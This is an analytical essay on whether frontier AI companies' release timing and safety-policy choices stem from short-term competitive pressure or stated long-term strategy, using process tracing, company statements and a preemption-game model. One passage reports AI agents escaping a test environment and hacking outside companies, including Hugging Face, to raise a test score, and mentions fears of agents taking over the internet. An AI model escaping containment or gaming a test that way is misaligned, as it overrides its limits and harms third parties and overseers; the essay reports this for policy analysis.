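# Short-term incentives and long-term strategy as explanations of AI companies' decisions

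## What are the two kinds of explanation, and what would count as evidence for each?

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For each new model, a developer has to choose a release date and decide how long to spend on pre-release testing for dangerous abilities and behaviour. It also has to decide whether to open the model to everyone at once or use a staged release, in which a few selected users get access first. Sometimes it must also decide whether to keep a safety promise or change it.

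In the United States the companies make these choices largely by themselves. The main state law on the subject, available online as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It requires the larger developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that nothing in California law sets a substantive standard for a model to meet before release, and that developers write most of the disclosures themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind this approach, which is that companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims.

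A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level of danger. A typical threshold is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Companies can also revise these policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026. A new version may tighten a promise, loosen it or only reword it, so the number of versions shows how often Anthropic revised the framework but not whether its promises became stronger or weaker.

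### The two explanations

A short-term explanation traces a decision to pressures the company felt over weeks or months, such as a rival's launch, a product release date, a funding round or a share listing. A long-term explanation traces it to a multi-year plan the company already had before the decision came up. Both are claims about causes, so anyone who offers one must hold that the company would have chosen differently without the pressure or plan in question.

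*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal study of AI risk, clearly states the short-term view. It says that many frontier developers are start-ups with enormous losses, and that a start-up can lose its investors if it fails to gain on competitors or grow as promised. Owners and managers therefore worry about survival as well as market share, and managers probably put near-term revenue ahead of long-term safety. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) applies a similar argument to OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. It concludes that the companies had structures for responsible AI, but that pressure to deploy weakened their influence. However, all three companies faced strong competition, so the comparison cannot show how well the same structures would have worked without it.

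The long-term view usually starts from a company's stated strategy, which is its public plan, whether or not that plan guides what the company does. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes Anthropic's pledge, in its share-listing documents, to help bring humanity safely into an era of transformative AI. In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI expresses concern about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) sets such statements beside the fact that these are private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors.

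A pledge does not by itself explain a decision. In a chapter of Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing* (2015), a handbook on explaining decisions from detailed evidence about single cases, the political scientist Alan Jacobs sets out what evidence is needed to show that an idea caused a decision. He writes about government policy, but the same requirements apply to companies. One has to show that the decision-makers really held the idea, that they applied it to the choice in question, and that it did not merely reflect their material circumstances at the time. A plan that managers recently drew up to justify what the market already demanded would not meet the third requirement, even if they sincerely believed in it.

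### Horizon, aim and origin

A decision has a time horizon (weeks or years), an aim (profit or mission) and an origin (outside pressure or the company's own plan), and almost any combination can occur. People who call a decision "short-term" often also mean that the company acted for money and that somebody outside forced it to.

A long-term strategy can have a commercial aim. A firm may forgo profit for years to dominate a market later, as Amazon did in its early years. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's listing papers, finds a similar strategy at the company. On this reading, the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this, and it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Such a plan may also serve a mission, but investors do not need to share the mission to see the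 plan's commercial value.

The opposite mismatch is a hasty decision made out of alarm about safety. Suppose testers discover that a model gives usable help with a pathogen, and managers withdraw it the next day at a heavy loss, with no analysis and no policy that covers the case. The managers were neither pursuing revenue nor following a plan.

The origin of a pressure can also vary independently of its purpose and time horizon. A company that assesses catastrophic risks only because SB 53 requires it to is responding to outside pressure, though the purpose of the work is safety. A launch date that managers chose themselves and then tied to staff bonuses is a short-term pressure from inside the company.

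Neither explanation is defined in terms of profit, so neither proof that a company wanted money nor proof that it was honestly worried settles which explanation is correct. This distinction is hard to apply because belief and interest tend to coincide. In politics, Jacobs observes, voters pick representatives who already share their views, so a representative's convictions and wish for re-election lead to the same vote. Something similar probably happens when investors choose which founders to back. A founder who thinks the world is safer with their own company in the lead will also get rich if it leads.

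### A model three weeks early

An invented case shows where the two explanations differ. Alder, an AI company, plans to release a model on 24 June. Two years ago, its board adopted a strategy of releasing each model as soon as it passes the tests in the safety framework, on the theory that small, frequent releases let outsiders find faults early. On 1 June a rival, Birch, launches a competing model, and on 3 June Alder releases its model, three weeks early.

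The short-term explanation is that Alder's managers feared losing customers to Birch, which had launched two days earlier, and shortened the schedule. The long-term explanation is that the tests finished early, the managers applied the board's rule, and the timing of Birch's launch was a coincidence.

| | If Birch's launch caused the early release | If Alder's plan caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Messages of 1 and 2 June about Birch and lost sales; the written case for release comes last | A test report and an approval from before 1 June that cite the board's rule |
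| Earlier plans | Bookings for outside testers up to 24 June, which staff cancel within 48 hours | A schedule with 24 June as the latest date; earlier models that also shipped when the tests ended |
| Cost to the company | Alder gives up testing time and gains sales, with access for every paying customer at once | Alder keeps all the conditions in its framework, even one that loses sales, such as a staged release |
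| Once the pressure is gone | The next model, with no rival launch near, takes the full schedule | The next model also ships when its tests end |

Both accounts predict an early release, so the release date alone can't distinguish between them. The useful evidence is in the features of the release. Wang (2026) makes this point about single cases in general: different causes can produce the same type of outcome, but the outcomes typically differ in their features, which an investigator can compare with what each hypothesis predicts.

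Behaviour after the pressure has gone is especially useful evidence, and it is never available to people commenting in launch week. It is hard to attribute a policy to incentives if it continues after they have turned against it. Jacobs cites Judith Goldstein's study of a century of American trade policy. In the decades after the Second World War, when free-trade ideas were dominant, Congress and successive presidents kept lowering tariffs even as the country's trade position worsened and well-organised lobbies demanded protection.

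If the board's strategy had instead been to stay within a month of the leading rival, because it believed that only companies at the front will shape the rules for AI, then responding to Birch's launch would be part of the strategy. Anxious messages on 1 June would fit both explanations. An early launch date would not show impatience either, since a company that prefers to wait can have good reason to launch early if a rival might do so.

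### Four tests

Political scientists classify evidence by how much it can prove. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts it by whether an explanation needs the evidence and whether the evidence is enough to establish the explanation. A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true, so failing it rules the explanation out, while passing it only leaves the explanation possible. A smoking gun is enough to confirm an explanation, but its absence weakens the explanation only a little. Evidence that is neither necessary nor sufficient is a straw in the wind, and evidence that is both is doubly decisive. Collier warns against using the labels rigidly. With that caution, they show what the answers to four questions about a company's decision can prove.

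1. Was the reason written down before the decision? Alder's original rule, two years old and precise enough to yield a release date, comes close to a smoking gun if the approval cites it. A sentence about benefiting humanity would suit a release on any day of the year and is a straw in the wind. Silence in the documents can count too, but only where the record is fairly full. Jacobs makes much of the fact that the German officials who designed the pension scheme of 1889 never discussed whether later governments might raid the fund. The transcripts were comprehensive, and some of those present would have gained by raising the danger. Outsiders rarely have anything as complete from an AI company.

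2. Did the timing follow the pressure? This is a hoop test for the short-term explanation: managers must have known of the pressure, or expected it, before they decided. Passing proves little in a crowded market, where some rival's launch comes shortly before almost any release. The order of events inside the company is more revealing. In Britain in 1925, ministers had an electoral reason to prefer pensions out of current taxes, yet Jacobs found that they first proposed a fund. Civil servants, who faced no voters, rejected it because they did not trust politicians to leave the money alone. That sequence counts against the electoral explanation. In Alder's case one would want to know when the date of 24 June dropped out of consideration, and whether the sales staff or the testers had dropped it.

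3. Did the choice cost the company something? A costly signal is an act that tells others about a company's aims because a company without those aims would not find it worth the price. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the real test of Anthropic's commitment comes if public benefit "becomes costly". Until then a company with a mission and a company with a good press office may behave identically. But cost is better evidence about aim than about horizon. The firm that loses money for years to capture a market pays heavily as well, so one has to ask whether the company could expect to earn the price back, and how soon.

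4. Would the rival account have predicted the same act? If so, the act is no help in choosing between them, however well it fits the favoured story.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, puts numbers on the last question. Write S for the short-term explanation, L for the long-term one and E for the evidence:

odds of S over L after E = odds before E × P(E given S) ÷ P(E given L)

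Suppose an observer starts at even odds between the two explanations, and E is Alder's release within two days of Birch's. If E has a probability of 0.6 under the short-term account and only 0.1 under the long-term account with the original rule, the odds become six to one in favour of the short-term account, or about 86 per cent. If the long-term strategy was instead to keep pace with rivals, E might have a probability of 0.5 under that account. The odds are then 1.2 to one, or about 55 per cent, and the observer has learned very little. These figures are made up, but the result depends so much on what the plan implied that an observer should establish this before accepting or rejecting the plan as an explanation.

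The calculation treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, but they need not be. In a 2019 addendum, Collier adopts Sherry Zaks's argument that rival explanations can also be compatible or overlap. For example, Alder's managers may have used Birch's launch as the occasion for a release that the plan already favoured. Some decisions result from neither short-term pressure nor a long-term plan.

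### Companies and insiders as witnesses

The reasons companies give for their decisions are evidence, because the people who give them were present when the decisions were made. But companies also have to consider how customers, regulators, recruits and investors will react to what they say. When a speaker has something to gain, Bennett and Checkel recommend that the researcher first estimate the speaker's likely motives and discount the statement accordingly, then use the statement to revise that estimate before weighing the next one. Statements against the speaker's own interest are more credible, such as Warren Buffett's calls for higher taxes on the rich. Private remarks generally deserve more weight than public ones, and spontaneous remarks differ in value from prepared ones.

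The bias can run in either direction. Jacobs notes that politicians tend to exaggerate public-spirited motives and hide selfish ones, which favours explanations based on ideas. Launch announcements probably have the same bias. Documents for investors can have the opposite one. Mowshowitz thinks that in its listing papers, Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company.

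The law helps a little in judging companies' stated reasons. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban makes lying about testing riskier, but the law does much less to expose motives, since a company can give a true reason for a change and leave out the more important one. A justification published after the change also doesn't show that the company had that reason beforehand.

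Anonymous insiders can supply what the company leaves out, but their accounts are open to the same doubts. A safety researcher who lost an argument has a motive to slant the story, and so does an executive who wants credit for a launch. Readers cannot judge these motives when they don't know who is speaking. Each insider also sees only part of the company. Testers know that they were given less time, for example, but they may not know what the board discussed. Even candid talk inside a company may be an attempt to win colleagues over.

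Dated documents are the best check on both kinds of witness, and a researcher can predict their contents before seeing them. Bennett and Checkel recount that Checkel, in a study of international organisations, used interviews and the available papers to predict what had happened in closed meetings, and the minutes later confirmed the predictions. Anyone with a theory about Alder could likewise write down now what its messages of 1 and 2 June should contain, in case a lawsuit makes them public.

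## What long-term strategies have the companies stated, and what would those strategies forbid?

A stated strategy helps to explain a decision only if it rules out some alternatives. The leading developers' published plans differ a good deal in how much they rule out, and most of the older plans rule out less now than when the companies wrote them.

### Anthropic and the "race to the top"

Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why people worried about AI would build it, arguing that safety research needs the most capable models. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. If future models are very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from experiments on large models too. Access to another company's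 model through an online service isn't enough, because researchers need to look inside a model and retrain it. A group that wants to do this research therefore has to build large models itself.

Amodei calls the wider plan a "race to the top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how he expects it to work:

1. Anthropic builds models at the frontier, so that rivals, recruits and customers pay attention to what it does.
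2. It takes precautions and still succeeds commercially, which shows that the precautions are workable.
3. Rivals adopt the precautions. They can copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they risk losing recruits and customers if they don't match its practices.

His main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own observation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how important the practice is.

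This strategy forbids Anthropic from keeping a valuable safety method secret to gain an edge, because the third step depends on rivals copying such methods. It also forbids dropping a precaution as soon as it loses sales, since rivals would conclude that the precaution was unworkable. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely.

The 2023 document goes further, describing a pessimistic scenario in which the safety problem is essentially unsolvable and Anthropic's job is to gather evidence and sound the alarm. In a slightly less bad scenario, the job might include halting AI progress while research catches up. The company says it should always act as if it may be in such a scenario unless it has sufficient evidence that it is not. Read literally, this rule is demanding because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.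 But Anthropic did not say what evidence would be sufficient, so outsiders cannot tell when the company has broken the rule.

Anthropic has also changed its strategy on how advanced its models need to be. In 2023, it worried that cautious researchers would end up far behind the frontier, which is a reason to stay close to the leaders but not to lead. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude to users once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. After the launch of ChatGPT, Amodei also said that Anthropic shouldn't build models far bigger than those other organisations were building.

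By October 2026 Amodei's emphasis had changed. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier. The November essay concedes that a leader also speeds up the whole field and that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

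The 2023 argument was about access to frontier-level models. A company can study such models from slightly behind the frontier, so the argument gave it a reason to stop there. The 2026 argument is about influence, and it sets no similar limit because a bigger lead may always bring more influence. Releasing a model well ahead of everyone else's would have needed a special justification under the 2023 version, but would be an ordinary part of the plan under the 2026 version.

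Some early supporters feel misled by the change. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What could be more topical on the EAF* includes the charge that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a new policy. If the charge is accurate, the strategy itself needs explaining. Anthropic's leaders may have learned from experience that influence depends on leading the field, or they may have adopted that belief after commercial success had put them in the lead.

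### OpenAI's Charter and gradual release

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This is the most specific sacrifice in any of the companies' strategies. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. The aim is to avoid a race in the last stage of development, when a few months of extra testing might matter most.

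On paper, the promise in OpenAI's Charter forbids the company from answering a careful rival's breakthrough by rushing out a model. In practice, OpenAI judges whether the rival is careful, whether it is close to AGI and whether OpenAI is closer, and the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. Not For Private Gain, a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, lists the promise and the rest of the Charter as still in place after the change. OpenAI and Anthropic kept competing through 2026, but that doesn't prove a breach, because OpenAI can consistently hold that Anthropic isn't ahead or isn't the kind of project it had in mind. To make the promise testable, OpenAI would have to say in advance which projects qualify.

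The Charter also states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough. From the start, the company had a principle that supported keeping up with the leaders as well as one that required giving way to one of them. Almost every decision to compete falls under the first principle, while the second applies only under conditions that OpenAI may never recognise as met.

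OpenAI adopted gradual release, which it calls iterative deployment, a little later. In 2019 the company worried that people would misuse its text generator GPT-2, so it published the model in stages over several months. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2026) says the worry was misplaced but led the company to iterative deployment, one of its most important discoveries. The strategy is meant to let society encounter, understand and adjust to each level of AI capability before the next arrives. Altman adds that "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time".

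This doctrine forbids a company from working in secret for years and then releasing something far more capable than anything the public has seen. It should also forbid releasing models so fast that nobody can adjust to one before the next appears. However, OpenAI sets no maximum increase in capability between releases and no minimum time between them. An early release is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was following the doctrine, since a company in a hurry would also release early and could cite the doctrine afterwards. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI held back a finished model because people had not yet adjusted to the previous one.

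OpenAI's current general statement is its April 2026 list of five principles, which are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Euronews (2026) compared them with the Charter, in which OpenAI had declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity, and noted the new emphasis on society adapting to each successive level of capability. The five principles do not include the promise to stop and assist. The closest statement is that OpenAI expects "periods" in which it will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before proceeding. That would be a real restriction, but the principles do not specify what would trigger it.

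In the principles, Altman also acknowledges that it looks weird for OpenAI to buy huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small, and he attributes the purchases to a belief in universal prosperity. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the principles also serve to justify business decisions, and that in the fifth OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to change course. Even so, outsiders can check one promise Altman makes, that OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change.

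### Google DeepMind and Meta

DeepMind's founders started the company in London in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Google bought it in 2014. In DeepMind's more recent statements, the same hope appears alongside concern about risk. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), Anca Dragan and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that AGI could help with drug discovery, economic growth and climate change, and they discuss how to prevent misuse and loss of control. These reasons for building AGI and for being careful do not settle whether Google should try to be first, or how long it should wait if a test goes badly.

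The AI principles Google published in 2018 excluded work on weapons. In February 2025 the company removed that exclusion, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI development at a time of global competition. Outsiders can check a ban on weapons work against the contracts a company signs, but the belief that democracies should lead rules out very little for an American company and gives it a reason to move faster.

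For several years, Meta's strategy was the easiest to check. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that it would build general intelligence and responsibly make it open source. This meant publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone could download and modify it. In his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that open models would spread power more widely and that outside scrutiny would make them safer. He also argued that they would keep Meta from depending on a competitor's closed system, as it already depended on Apple's phones. He added that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue.

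A company with this strategy should not keep its best model to itself. But in *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Zuckerberg wrote that systems far beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, as a closed model, and said it hoped to open later versions.

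The safety reason is plausible, because Zuckerberg had already said in interviews in 2024 that Meta would not open a model if a qualitative change in its abilities made that irresponsible. The commercial reason is at least as plausible, because the 2024 argument depended on Meta having no wish to sell access, and that assumption becomes harder to maintain as the cost of training rises. The two explanations predict different behavior. If safety was the cause, Meta should be able to name the dangerous ability that made it close the model, and should keep publishing models that lack it. If money was the cause, Meta should start charging for access and should keep even fairly harmless models closed when they sell well.

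### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In 2026 several companies added to their strategies a wish for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic moved first, on 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, which describes its proposal as the first explicit call by a frontier developer for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

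On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to score higher on a test. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed within days. In it, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

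Then, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of badly behaved agents might do with greater abilities. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

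The essay has a three-step plan. In the first step, each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments help with this step because some of these agreements are legally difficult. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

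The sequel appeared on 30 November. It outlines a law that would require risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit both AI-driven self-improvement and the general pace of progress. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic has imposed on itself a new 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research aimed at improving future models. Amodei again rejected a general halt as "infeasible and undesirable". This is compatible with the June proposal, since one can want a way to slow or halt development without wanting to use it yet.

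Rivals quickly supported the September essay. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman agreed and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, whose company sells Anthropic a large amount of data-centre capacity, wrote "Dario is right". According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), a hostile editorial, Google DeepMind also supported the essay.

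Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, recounts that President Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China and called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Three days later, neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the position they had just endorsed. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception of the November proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

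Most of what these calls would forbid depends on what others do. A company that promises to slow down if everyone else does can release models as fast as it likes until there is an agreement, so a quick launch in October 2026 isn't evidence that its support was insincere. Support can also commit a company to nothing, as Musk's three words did, so it isn't evidence of sincerity. The commitments that already bind are evaluator access, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised, and Anthropic's 14-day wait. The calls should also restrain lobbying. A company that asks for a law in public and works to weaken it in private can't cite competitive pressure as it could for a quick launch, because the law would bind its rivals too.

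### Does "we must stay at the frontier" explain anything?

Anthropic's strategy and OpenAI's Charter share the premise that a company has to be at the frontier to do good there. Critics object that this premise permits almost any competitive move. A company could say that it released a model early to protect its influence over others, or that it delayed one to set an example. It could also say that raising billions of dollars or entering a new market pays for the computing power that the frontier requires. If a strategy fits all of these decisions, it does not explain why the company made any one of them.

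In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed to conflict with its warnings. They included $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei replied that some items were mistakes, but that a good fraction were "consequences of Anthropic's basic theory of change". In other words, he thought the strategy required many of the acts that Calvin had offered as evidence against it. Amodei may well be right, but an ordinary commercial company with no mission would also have bought the computing power, so the purchase does little to show whether short-term incentives or long-term strategy explains Anthropic's decisions.

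A different criticism is that the strategy requires more than Anthropic has done. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), considers the claim that a company cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than its competitors. He is unsure whether that justifies building a technology that threatens everyone's life, but he is confident that anyone who relies on this argument must do everything in their power to change the circumstances that make it necessary. Nobody could show that they had met that standard, so his example is a more useful test. Soares says that Amodei changed the subject when a television interviewer asked him in September whether he believed that AI could kill all humans. A plain answer would have been a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a data centre, and a company that wanted to change the circumstances would have good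 reason to answer plainly.

Defenders of the frontier strategy can reply that it has always come with conditions. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" for the present stage of AI development, but subject to potentially very demanding safety constraints. A company that follows this strategy will fall behind rather than break a constraint, unlike one that merely wants to win. Observers can therefore look for the particular sacrifices the strategy would require.

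| Stated strategy | A sacrifice it implies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's race to the top | Keeping a precaution that loses customers; giving away useful safety methods | Dropping the precaution once a rival without it gains sales |
| OpenAI's promise to stop and assist | Helping a careful rival that is about to succeed | Accepting that a rival meets the conditions and still competing with it |
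| OpenAI's gradual release | Holding a finished model until people have adjusted to the last one | Releasing it while known problems with the last one are getting worse |
| Meta's openness in 2024 | Publishing the weights of its best model | Closing that model without naming a danger |
| The pacing plan of 2026 | Letting evaluators see embarrassing facts; waiting 14 days | Shutting evaluators out, or skipping the wait when a rival is close |

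Amodei says Anthropic has made such sacrifices, and *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports his list of nine. This answers the objection in principle, because a strategy that implies specific sacrifices can fail a test. But buying computing power is still not evidence either way, even if a delayed launch turns out to be strong evidence.

The tests also work only if companies set the conditions in advance. Anthropic's safety framework once committed the company to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable, but the third version dropped that commitment. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. The change removed the clearest test outsiders could have used to tell whether the company was following its strategy.

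Another possible test is how much of a lead a company would give up. Mowshowitz argues that if the race to the top works from second place, as Amodei admits it partly does, Anthropic could lead on safety without drawing its rivals into a faster race on capabilities. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's conduct a bolder plan to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use the lead for safety research. Anthropic has not announced such a plan, but if CA23 is right, the company will at some point stop while it is ahead. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month by then. A pause that short would be hard to tell from an ordinary product delay unless Anthropic announced the pause's purpose when it began.

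## Why would a company that prefers to wait release early?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he would probably support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, a theoretical study by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange and examines why coordination is so hard.

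Even a patient company may release earlier than it would like because a rival might otherwise release first. Economists call this preemption and have studied it since the 1980s. In 2026, several of them applied the idea to AI. If they are right, a company with a very long horizon may release almost as early as one that cares only about this year.

### The release game

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) is the classic analysis. In its model, two firms each decide when to adopt a new technology. The threat of preemption leaves them with equal profits, because if adopting first were more profitable, the firm due to go second would plan to adopt earlier until the difference disappeared.

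Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint marked as preliminary, adapts this game to AI. Two companies start work on a model at time 0, and each chooses one release date. The quality of a model after t periods of work is

q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt)

Model quality rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1, at a rate set by γ. The first company to release gets a share α of the market, which is more than half, and the other gets 1 − α. Both discount future income at a rate r, so income at time t is worth e^(−rt) times as much as the same income today. An impatient company has a high r. Each company's payoff is its market share times the quality of its model, discounted back to the start.

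A company with no rival keeps working as long as the model's quality is growing by a larger percentage per period than the discount rate. It therefore releases at

(1/γ) · ln((γ + r)/r)

With γ = 1 and r = 0.1, this is 2.40 periods. By then the model has reached 91 per cent of its maximum quality, and the discounted value of the whole market is 0.715.

Now add a rival and let the first mover's share be 60 per cent. Suppose both companies plan to release at 2.40 and split the market, which would give each of them 0.358. A company that goes a moment earlier gets 60 per cent of practically the same total, or 0.429. Its rival can work this out too and plans to go earlier still. The dates stop moving only when the model would be so unfinished that 60 per cent of the market for it is worth no more than 40 per cent of the market for a finished model later. This happens at the time t* that satisfies

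α · e^(−rt*) · q(t*) = (1 − α) × the lone company's best discounted value

The right-hand side is 0.4 × 0.715 = 0.286, which gives t* = 0.72. One company releases its model then, at 51 per cent of maximum quality. The other can no longer be first, so it waits until 2.40. Both earn 0.286, a fifth less than if they had both waited and shared the market.

Qi is unclear about the last step, writing in one place that both companies release at t* and in another that the follower waits for the lone company's date. Only the second fits the equations. If both released at 0.72 and split the market, each would earn 0.238, so either would do better by waiting.

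The effect of patience is surprisingly small. At r = 0.01, a company loses about 1 per cent of an income's value for each period it waits, instead of about 10 per cent. The lone company now waits 4.62 periods, but the leader in a race waits only 1.01. Ten times as much patience has added 2.2 periods to the lone company's wait and 0.3 to the leader's. Solving Qi's equation for other market shares, again with γ = 1, gives these release dates:

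| | r = 0.1 | r = 0.01 | r close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.40 | 4.62 | no upper limit |
| Leader, first mover gets 51% | 1.67 | 2.71 | 3.24 |
| Leader, first mover gets 60% | 0.72 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Leader, first mover gets 70% | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

In the last column, a company that values the distant future as much as the present would wait almost indefinitely if it were alone, but would release after 1.10 periods if it had a rival and the first to release took a 60 per cent share. An early release in a race is therefore poor evidence of a short horizon. The release date is better evidence when being first is worth little, as in the 51 per cent row, where patience lengthens the wait by a full period or more.

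So the size of the first mover's share matters a great deal, but Qi assumes a value (0.7 in the main example) without estimating one. It is reasonable to expect some advantage, because early users supply data that improve the next model, a company can use its best model to speed up its own research, and customers who have built their work around one product find it hard to switch. But a company that releases a new model every few months can also win customers back, which the game leaves out because it allows each company only one release.

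Qi's game also assumes that a better system always does less harm. This is reasonable for a product whose main fault is making mistakes, but not for an AI system that becomes more able to help with a cyberattack as its general quality improves. The game therefore describes the temptation to release an unfinished product better than the temptation to release a dangerous one.

Under Qi's equations, a compulsory waiting period between finishing a model and releasing it should delay the release without changing when companies finish. The wait reduces the leader's and the follower's payoffs by the same factor, which cancels out. Qi claims instead that the wait would make companies finish earlier, with worse models.

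### What patience does change

Even in this game, patience changes how long the company that comes second waits, because its release date no longer affects its market share. An impatient follower waits 2.40 periods and a patient one waits 4.62. An observer would therefore learn more about a company's time horizon from how long it works on a model after a rival has released first than from a launch in which it was first.

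Patience can also affect whether companies race. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from adopting first is small enough, both firms can adopt late in equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing its date alone. The gain might be that small where a rival could match any launch within days. In Qi's version without binding promises, the companies cannot both delay in equilibrium, because the first mover keeps its larger share however short its lead was. Qi finds that they can both delay if they can make promises that others can check and can punish them for breaking, and that the delay is easier to sustain if they are patient.

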